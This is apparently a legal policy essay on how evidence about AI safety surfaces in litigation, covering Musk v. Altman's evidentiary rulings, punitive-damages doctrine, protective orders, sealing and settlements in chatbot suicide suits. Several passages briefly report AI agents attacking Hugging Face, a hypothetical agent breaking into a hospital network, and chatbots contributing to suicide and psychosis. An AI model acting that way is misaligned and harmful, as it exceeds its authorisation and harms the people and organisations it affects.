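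On March 25, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks without more progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to press on anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them adequately. Musk's lawyers had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, and she held that an expert can't simply pass on what others have said out of court. She also found under Rule 403 that, to the extent the opinion relied on those unsupported numbers, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

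This first ruling was fairly narrow. The judge found Russell qualified to discuss AI's risks, and she rejected OpenAI's argument that his opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined the company's safety practices. An expert with access to a developer's test results might have met her objection by calculating a probability from them.

On April 30, before Russell took the stand, she gave a broader reason. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked again to present evidence about extinction and told her, "We all could die because of AI." According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she replied that Russell could discuss the risks she had found credible, but not extinction or catastrophe. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, and she refused to let the issue sidetrack a case about a charitable trust. She thought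 a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also found it ironic that Musk was building a competing AI company despite the dangers his lawyer described.

Better statistics would have addressed much of the March ruling but not this one, because a judge can exclude even the most rigorous estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe if the claim does not depend on that risk.

Russell testified the following Monday. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he told jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that drive some chatbot users into psychosis. He also warned that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, would gain a large and growing lead. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI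 Case* (2026) adds cyberattacks and misaligned AI to the list. It also notes that his job was not to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies, so Musk's lawyers needed other evidence that the company had done wrong.

The jurors heard about extinction anyway, from Musk. When he explained why he had helped start OpenAI, he said AI might cure every disease but "could also kill everyone". A witness can describe his fears to explain his motives without proving that the fears were justified. For the same reason, a plaintiff who wants a jury to hear about catastrophic risk would probably do better with an executive's worried email than with an outside expert. The email would be evidence of what the executive believed when he approved the launch, whether or not he was right.

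### The safety evidence jurors did hear

The judge kept extinction out of the trial but still allowed evidence about OpenAI's safety record, because Musk had to show that the company had departed from its mission, and how it treated safety was part of that question.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that the company became more interested in products and disbanded both of its long-term safety teams. Her team had worked on preparing the world for superhuman systems, and the other on keeping AI under human control. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done", according to Piedmont Exedra. Some of her testimony hurt Musk. She thought his own company, xAI, probably had an inferior approach to safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider.

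The most specific evidence concerned the internal board that was supposed to review models before release. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo. She said he had wrongly claimed that the legal department had told him the model did not need the board's review before its launch in India, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Sarkari Forms' repost of the Business Insider report. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, answered "no" in recorded testimony when lawyers asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal department clearing a model to skip the review.

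These accounts are close to what plaintiffs in a bridging suit hope to find. In them, senior people testify under oath about whether a chief executive got around a safety check that applied to whole models. Florida makes what appears to be the same allegation in its complaint against OpenAI.

Other directors' testimony was less clearly about safety. Shivon Zilis said the board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But Zilis now works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Helen Toner testified that when the directors fired Altman in 2023, they were worried more about his leadership than about ChatGPT's safety, and thought he misrepresented what other people had said. Miller (2026) reports that several defense witnesses disputed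 the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments.

David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, explained why skipped reviews mattered to Musk's claim. He told jurors that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, so its board could not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without the required review and misled people about it. He said this would be true even if the model turned out to be safe.

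Gonzalez Rogers applied the hearsay rule strictly. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. She excluded a series of posts from May 17, 2024, in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. The posts are presumably Jan Leike's, since his complaint about "shiny products" dates from that day. If Leike had written the same words in a company chat while he still worked there, the hearsay rule probably wouldn't have kept them out, because a plaintiff can generally use employees' statements about their work against their employer.

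She also excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's firing, including passages that a lawyer had quoted to McCauley in her deposition. The judge allowed questions about an article in *The Economist* because McCauley and Toner had written it. Florida and the chatbot families take many of their allegations from the press. At trial they will need internal documents or testimony from the people the reporters interviewed.

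The judge also excluded some of OpenAI's evidence. Its witnesses could say that it had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation. They could mention its negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its restructuring, but not the fact that neither had objected. Both times the judge wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" on a side issue. A developer that wanted to impress the jury in a suicide case with its work on biological safety could expect a similar ruling.

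The trial ended on May 18, after three weeks, and the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found that the statute of limitations barred both his claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public (2026)). Neither the jury nor the judge therefore decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had lied about the safety reviews. The testimony still became public, and the judge had told the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. (US District Court for the Northern District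 of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026)).

### Why an injury case is different

Musk's claim made OpenAI's founding mission a central issue, and safety was part of that mission. An injury claim doesn't put the mission at issue. Schizer could say that a skipped review was a breach even if it did no harm, but a family suing for negligence over a death has to connect the skipped review to that death.

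The Raines, for example, might want to call Campbell. OpenAI would object that her team was preparing for superhuman AI and would never have tested how a chatbot talks to a depressed teenager. They might also want McCauley's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo. But Adam used GPT-4o, a later model, so the earlier episode would count as another act under Rule 404(b) or its California equivalent. The family would have to offer it to prove something other than Altman's character, such as that he knew the review board existed and what it was for.

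Gonzalez Rogers excluded extinction testimony from Musk's suit, although the safe development of AI was part of OpenAI's charitable purpose. A judge hearing a claim over one suicide would have even more reason to exclude it. The state consumer suits are closer to Musk's, because Florida and the eight other states allege that OpenAI misled the public about its commitment to safety.

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack may be the closest yet to the trial she imagined, and it may have no jury. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties. A judge may well decide the nuisance claim too, as one did in the lead paint case. Judges who sit alone tend to admit evidence more freely, because unfair prejudice is mostly a concern about how jurors will use the evidence. An expert on loss of control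 would also be discussing the subject of the suit, though he would still need a reliable basis for any probability he gave.

### Punitive damages and danger to other people

Weil's proposal would make catastrophic risk relevant to an ordinary injury case by basing punitive damages on it. *Musk v. Altman* gives little guidance on whether a judge would allow this, because Gonzalez Rogers said before the trial that punitive damages were unlikely to be available. The main obstacle is constitutional due process, which limits the size of these awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's harm or potential harm, and how it compares with the civil penalties for similar misconduct.

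The precedent most favorable to Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). An oil company had used a bogus legal claim to try to reduce the royalties it owed. The jury awarded $19,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, about 526 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the award, and the lead opinion reasoned that the scheme could have cost its victims millions if it had worked. The opinion quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck only breaks a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars in punitive damages. An AI developer that endangers a city but injures only one person is in a similar position.

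Ten years later the Court was much stricter. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against them. They had shown the jury evidence of the insurer's nationwide practices over twenty years, much of which had nothing to do with claims like theirs. The Court threw out the punitive award. It objected that the case had become "a platform to expose, and punish, the perceived deficiencies" of the company's national operations, and a bridging suit could be described in similar terms. The Court held that a company's dissimilar acts cannot be the basis for punitive damages, and that few punitive awards exceeding the compensation by more than a single-digit ratio will be constitutional.

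Weil's formula produced punitive damages of $100 million for a $1 million injury. A 9-to-1 ratio would allow $9 million. Utah's highest court chose roughly that figure when the State Farm case returned to it, with compensation of almost exactly $1 million. But the Supreme Court had suggested that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be nearer to 1-to-1, which would allow only $1 million. The California Supreme Court imposed a 1-to-1 limit in *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), an employment case with about $1.9 million in compensation. A comparison with civil penalties would not support Weil's figure either, since the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

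The difference between these limits could change a developer's decision. In Weil's example, the injury has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a $50,000 safeguard would prevent both the injury and the disaster:

| Punitive damages | Total owed after the injury | Expected cost to the developer | Worth buying the $50,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| $1 million (1-to-1) | $2 million | $20,000 | No |
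| $9 million (9-to-1) | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $100 million (Weil) | $101 million | $1.01 million | Yes |

A 9-to-1 award would therefore be enough to justify the safeguard in this example. If the safeguard cost $200,000, only Weil's figure would be enough, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm of about five times its cost.

The Court has said that higher ratios may be allowed when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss. A case in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and did $5,000 of damage might qualify if the developer had knowingly run the agent without monitoring. A wrongful-death case probably would not, because the compensation would be large.

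*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) largely prevents plaintiffs from escaping the ratio by counting potential harm, as the Court did in *TXO*. The Court explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm the plaintiff might have suffered, so a plaintiff could not add the potential deaths of a million strangers. The family of someone who has died can hardly claim that the same conduct might have hurt him more. The woman in the San Francisco stalking case might argue that her former partner could have killed her, and Hugging Face might argue that the agents could have destroyed its business.

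But *Williams* does let plaintiffs show danger to strangers as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court said a lawyer may argue that conduct which harmed nobody else "nonetheless posed a grave risk to the public". This is probably the best authority for telling a jury in an injury case about catastrophic risk.

The plaintiff still has to show that the conduct that harmed him also created the wider catastrophic risk. Rushing a launch might do both, but leaving out a filter for suicide-related content would not.

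Jurors may find the ruling hard to follow. They can award more because the danger to the public makes the developer's conduct worse, but they can't add anything to punish the developer directly for harming strangers. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Williams*, wrote, "This nuance eludes me." The Court requires judges to protect defendants from this confusion when the risk of it is significant, and some judges might do so by excluding the evidence or sharply limiting it. Even so, Oregon's highest court upheld the $79.5 million award in *Williams* again, at about 97 times the compensation, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let it stand without ruling on the ratio.

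In the hypothetical suicide case, the developer could ask the judge to divide the trial so that jurors decide whether it is liable before they consider whether to punish it. In the first phase, they might see minutes with the words "biological tests" replaced by "other safety tests". In the second, the family could ask the judge to restore the original words, because the kind of danger the executives accepted would now bear on how blameworthy they were. There would be no second phase if the jury found for the developer in the first.

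## What reaches the public: secrecy orders and settlements

If the developer in the hypothetical suicide case settles before trial, no jury will read the launch minutes. Public access to them then depends mainly on whether a lawyer has already filed them with the court. The public has no general right to see documents exchanged in discovery, but once a lawyer attaches a document to a motion, it becomes part of the court's record, which is presumptively open.

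### Why filing a document matters

The leading case on discovery is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation, and the newspapers demanded the names of the group's donors. After members described threats and attacks, the trial judge ordered the group to hand over the names but forbade the newspapers to publish them. The justices unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that the newspapers could get the names only because the discovery rules forced the group to disclose them, so a judge with good cause could limit how the newspapers used them. The order did not cover anything the newspapers learned elsewhere. Similarly, a protective order in the suicide case would not stop a reporter from publishing minutes that an employee had leaked.

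Without a protective order, a party can generally share the documents it receives in discovery, as Robert Bilott did when he sent DuPont's to regulators. Lawyers usually agree on a protective order early in the case, before the plaintiff has read the documents it will cover.

The rule for sealing court files is much stricter. Kenneth Kamakana, a Honolulu police detective, claimed that his department had transferred him for reporting other officers' misconduct. *Public wins fight to view court files* (Dooley, 2006) reports that the city paid him $650,000 to settle in 2003. The *Honolulu Advertiser* had asked for the records, which the court had sealed with both sides' agreement. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Hawaii and California, ruled for the newspaper. It held that a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal papers attached to a motion that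 could decide the case, such as one for summary judgment. The court wrote that the risk of embarrassment or more lawsuits "will not, without more, compel the court to seal its records", in a passage quoted by *Hawaii Five-O* (2006), a post on a trade-secrets blog. A developer therefore couldn't seal launch minutes attached to such a motion just because other families might use them in their own lawsuits.

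A company needs only good cause to keep papers attached to minor motions sealed. In a 2016 case about Chrysler cars, the Ninth Circuit applied a stricter test to papers attached to any motion more than tangentially related to the merits.

In California's state courts, a judge can seal a record only after finding that an overriding interest supports secrecy, that disclosure would probably damage that interest, and that no narrower measure would protect it. The parties' agreement is not enough. If a family's lawyers want to file a document that the developer has marked confidential, the developer generally has ten days to ask the judge to seal it. If it doesn't ask, the clerk puts the document in the public file.

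However, these state rules do not apply to papers filed with discovery motions. In a suicide case, the two sides would most likely fight over biological test results in such a motion, so a judge could read the results, decide they were irrelevant, and leave them confidential without making any of those findings. The minutes are more likely to become public because the family would need them to oppose summary judgment.

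### How judges apply these rules

Judges rarely turn down a protective order that both sides want. In *Secrecy by Stipulation* (2024), Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues used machine learning to search the dockets of 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012. About 45 percent of requests for protective orders were joint, and judges denied about 4 percent of the joint requests. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 had never denied one.

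The researchers also read 300 of the orders that judges had granted. Only 32 percent mentioned "good cause", the legal standard, and 17 percent gave reasons specific to the case. Some judges may have discussed the terms with the lawyers informally, which the docket wouldn't show. In the Ninth Circuit, judges don't need to find good cause for an order both sides have agreed to, but if someone later challenges the secrecy of a document, the company has to justify keeping it secret.

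Plaintiffs' lawyers agree to these orders because they want the documents quickly. West Virginia's former chief deputy attorney general told Reuters that the state had accepted secrecy in its OxyContin case to get the evidence and avoid a long court fight. The Meltons' lawyers also agreed to a protective order in their suit against General Motors over the ignition switch. The judge who signed it explained that "the role of litigation is not to regulate GM". Brooke Melton's mother said the family had wanted to warn people still driving the cars. A former chief lawyer for the federal car-safety regulator said the agency could have acted sooner if it had had the evidence.

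Judges seem almost as willing to seal court files, despite the stricter standard. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, returns to the data and covers more than 2 million cases filed from 2005 to 2011. Judges granted about 90 percent of requests to seal. The other side opposed only about one request in fourteen, and three-quarters received no recorded response. The high success rate doesn't prove that judges were careless, since lawyers may ask only when they have a strong case. But of the more than 600 sealing orders the researchers read, half cited no legal standard, and most of the others cited the wrong one, typically the weaker standard for protective orders. Only 3 percent contained a specific finding of fact.

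Most lawsuits contain no sealed documents. The study found at least one sealed document in about 3 percent of all civil cases and 10 percent of those that reached summary judgment.

Secrecy is much more common in suits over dangerous products. Levine and Girion's testimony to Congress, *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* (2019), described a Reuters investigation of 3.2 million federal suits from 2006 to 2016. Judges had allowed sealed material in at least 65 percent of the product liability cases. That figure is probably so high partly because courts consolidate these suits, so one sealing order can cover thousands.

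The reporters then spent months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of consolidated product cases from the previous twenty years. They used unredacted passages and other public filings to work out what the sealed papers contained. In about half of the groups, judges had sealed evidence relevant to health and safety, and in 85 percent of those they gave no explanation. Reuters also reported that hundreds of thousands of people died or were seriously injured by allegedly defective products after judges had sealed evidence about those products. This figure doesn't show how many people would have avoided harm if the evidence had been public, because some would have used the products anyway.

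All three studies cover federal courts and mostly older cases, while many of the chatbot suits are in California's state courts. Mahoney, in *Countering Secrecy*, advises other plaintiffs' lawyers that state courts are often more skeptical of secrecy orders. But West Virginia's OxyContin case was in a state court, where state law required the judge to weigh the public's interest, and he told Reuters he had sealed the evidence "because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it" (Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019)).

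### Settlement and the end of *Garcia*

The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that trials ended 11.5 percent of federal civil cases in 1962 and 1.8 percent in 2002. The share has since fallen below 1 percent. Many of the other cases end in dismissal or summary judgment, but a strong injury claim that survives those stages usually settles.

Individual injury claims normally settle by private contract, which the parties often don't file with the court. The company typically admits nothing, and the plaintiff promises not to discuss the terms. The protective order usually outlasts the case and may require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the company's documents. Anything under seal stays sealed unless someone asks a judge to release it. If the parties settle before summary judgment, the most important documents may never have entered the court file.

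This seems to have happened in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's death. A court filing on January 7, 2026, disclosed a settlement that also included Character.AI's founders. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The agreement was still only "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

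No substantial set of internal documents from either company appears to have become public through the case. The public record consists mainly of Garcia's complaint, which quotes some of her son's conversations with the chatbot, and Judge Conway's May 2025 ruling. In September 2025, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI called them confidential trade secrets. The settlement ended her chance to learn what Google had known about the app.

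The suit may have had other benefits. In November 2025, before it settled, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's ruling. Families who sued to make chatbots safer might reasonably count this as a success, but the suit did little to help anyone learn how the companies assess dangerous models.

A case can continue after one defendant settles. In the first social media trial in Los Angeles, Snap settled a week before jury selection and TikTok settled hours before jury selection was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial and lost. Similarly, if some families in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding settle, the others can keep using the documents OpenAI has handed over.

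### Ways evidence still gets out

| Route | Who can use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to unseal | Anyone, including reporters and nonprofits | Once a document is in the court file, even years after a settlement |
| Sharing clause | Plaintiffs' lawyers in related cases | During discovery, if the protective order allows it |
| State law against concealing hazards | In Florida and Texas, the press as well as the parties | When a party seeks secrecy, and sometimes afterward |
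| Document archive | Usually a state attorney general | During settlement talks |
| Testimony in open court | Either side | At a trial or public hearing |

When someone moves to unseal a court file, the company has the burden of justifying secrecy. Rich Barber's nine-year-old son died in 2000 when a Remington rifle went off as the boy's mother was unloading it. Barber did not know that another Montana family had already sued over the same model, because a federal court had sealed the file. In 2012 a judge partly granted his request to open it. *[Sealed Document]* cites research by Elizabeth Rowe, who found that outsiders opposed secrecy in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases with a motion to seal. An outsider has to pay a lawyer to fight for papers that may be dull, and the docket may describe them only as "Sealed Document".

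Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026) proposes awarding legal fees to outsiders who successfully challenge companies' secrecy, to make such challenges easier. The Stanford center behind the research is also hiring a lawyer to contest sealing requests, according to Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026). An AI safety group could contest sealing requests in the chatbot cases without having to find a plaintiff or prove the usual kind of injury, but it could gain access only to documents that someone else had filed.

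A sharing clause lets plaintiffs' lawyers pass documents to lawyers in similar cases, who must also keep them confidential. The Ninth Circuit said in 2003 that it strongly favors giving litigants in such cases access to one another's discovery. For example, the Tumbler Ridge families' lawyers might benefit from what the San Francisco plaintiffs have learned about how OpenAI reviews dangerous accounts. The public would not see the documents at first, but another plaintiff might file them in court or use them at trial.

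Florida and Texas restrict secrecy in litigation more than most states do. Florida forbids judges to conceal a "public hazard" and will not enforce a private agreement that conceals one. Texas presumes that court records are open, including some settlements and unfiled discovery that concern a probable danger to public health or safety. California legislators considered a similar law on product defects and environmental hazards in 2022 but did not pass it.

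These laws apply much more readily to evidence from a suicide case than to evidence of catastrophic risk. Florida defines a public hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". The families can argue that a chatbot that has contributed to one death is likely to contribute to another. A model's ability to help make a pathogen has not yet injured anyone, so it would probably fall outside the definition. OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company, but a court would have to decide whether the attack counted as an injury. The Texas rule requires the danger to be probable, which is difficult to show for a rare disaster. Both laws therefore exclude much of the evidence about risks that standing rules also make it hard to sue over.

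State attorneys general can negotiate for a public archive of company documents when they settle, as Minnesota's did with the tobacco companies. In 2021, the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to make tens of thousands of documents public when it settled with states over its work for opioid makers. Florida, California and the eight states suing OpenAI could demand similar terms. A family could also ask for them, but might have to accept less money in return.

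Testimony given in open court is the hardest evidence to make secret again. The evidence in *Musk v. Altman* about skipped safety reviews stayed public even though Musk lost. However, a plaintiff usually has to refuse every settlement offer to reach trial.

Leaking documents in breach of a protective order can be expensive. David Egilman, an expert witness in a suit over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave the *New York Times* internal records from the drug's maker, Eli Lilly. He paid Lilly $100,000 in 2007 to settle the dispute. Lilly later pleaded guilty over its marketing of the drug and agreed to pay $1.4 billion.

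### When secrecy protects the public

The usual argument for confidentiality is that a lawsuit should not give strangers access to a company's files. The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* points out that most civil suits are private disputes, and that outside court such a dispute would give nobody a reason to search the other side's papers and publish the results. Confidentiality also helps plaintiffs, because a company that trusts the protective order has less reason to resist handing over documents. In the chatbot cases, it also protects the families' medical records and other users' conversations.

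An AI developer's safety records raise a more serious concern because some could help an attacker. A report on a biological test might include the questions testers asked, the tricks they used to get past the model's safeguards, its answers, and its score. The answers could be dangerous no matter who published them. The tricks might work on other companies' models, and a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The score alone is much less useful, though an attacker could use it to choose which model to try.

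Judges already accept national security and trade secrets as grounds for sealing. Instructions for getting past a safeguard may be neither, but preventing mass violence would surely count as an overriding interest under California's rules. The judge would still have to decide which passages were dangerous. A developer has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because the same report might show that it launched a model with weak safeguards. Most judges are not qualified to tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one, but the judge could appoint an independent expert to read the report privately and recommend redactions. If the developer had already published the score in a system card, it would have little reason to object to its appearing in a public court file.

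Redaction works well for the launch minutes, which might need no cuts. It works less well for test results, because readers, including outside scientists, may need to see the questions and answers to judge whether the test behind a "high risk" rating was any good.

Time limits on sealing could help with cybersecurity evidence. The logs of the Hugging Face attack might reveal flaws that other attackers could use, but the danger would mostly pass once engineers had fixed those flaws. Courts are supposed to lift a seal when the reason for it no longer applies, so a judge could set a date for reviewing it. Instructions for making a pathogen might have to stay secret indefinitely, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way engineers fix software.

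A judge can also let the plaintiff's lawyers show documents to regulators but not to the public. In 2016, the federal car-safety regulator issued guidance encouraging judges to write this exception into protective orders, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission later did the same. The exception might have been enough in the Melton case, where the regulator needed the evidence more urgently than newspapers did. In 2004, a Los Angeles judge released records of GM's research on stronger car roofs, which had been secret for a decade, to plaintiffs who wanted to give them to regulators. The government raised its roof-strength standard five years later, though Levine and Girion do not show that the records caused the change.

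Lawyers who wait too long to ask for permission to share documents may be refused. Philip Thomas, who represented a nurse suing Purdue over OxyContin, received more than 250 boxes of documents and wanted to send 21 of the documents to the Food and Drug Administration. Purdue said they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge in Mississippi agreed.

In an AI case, the protective order could let the plaintiff's lawyers send safety records to California's Office of Emergency Services or to federal officials who evaluate models for weapons risks. That would suit biological test results, because those officials could examine the dangerous details without publishing them. But the officials could do nothing, and the public might never know they had received a warning.
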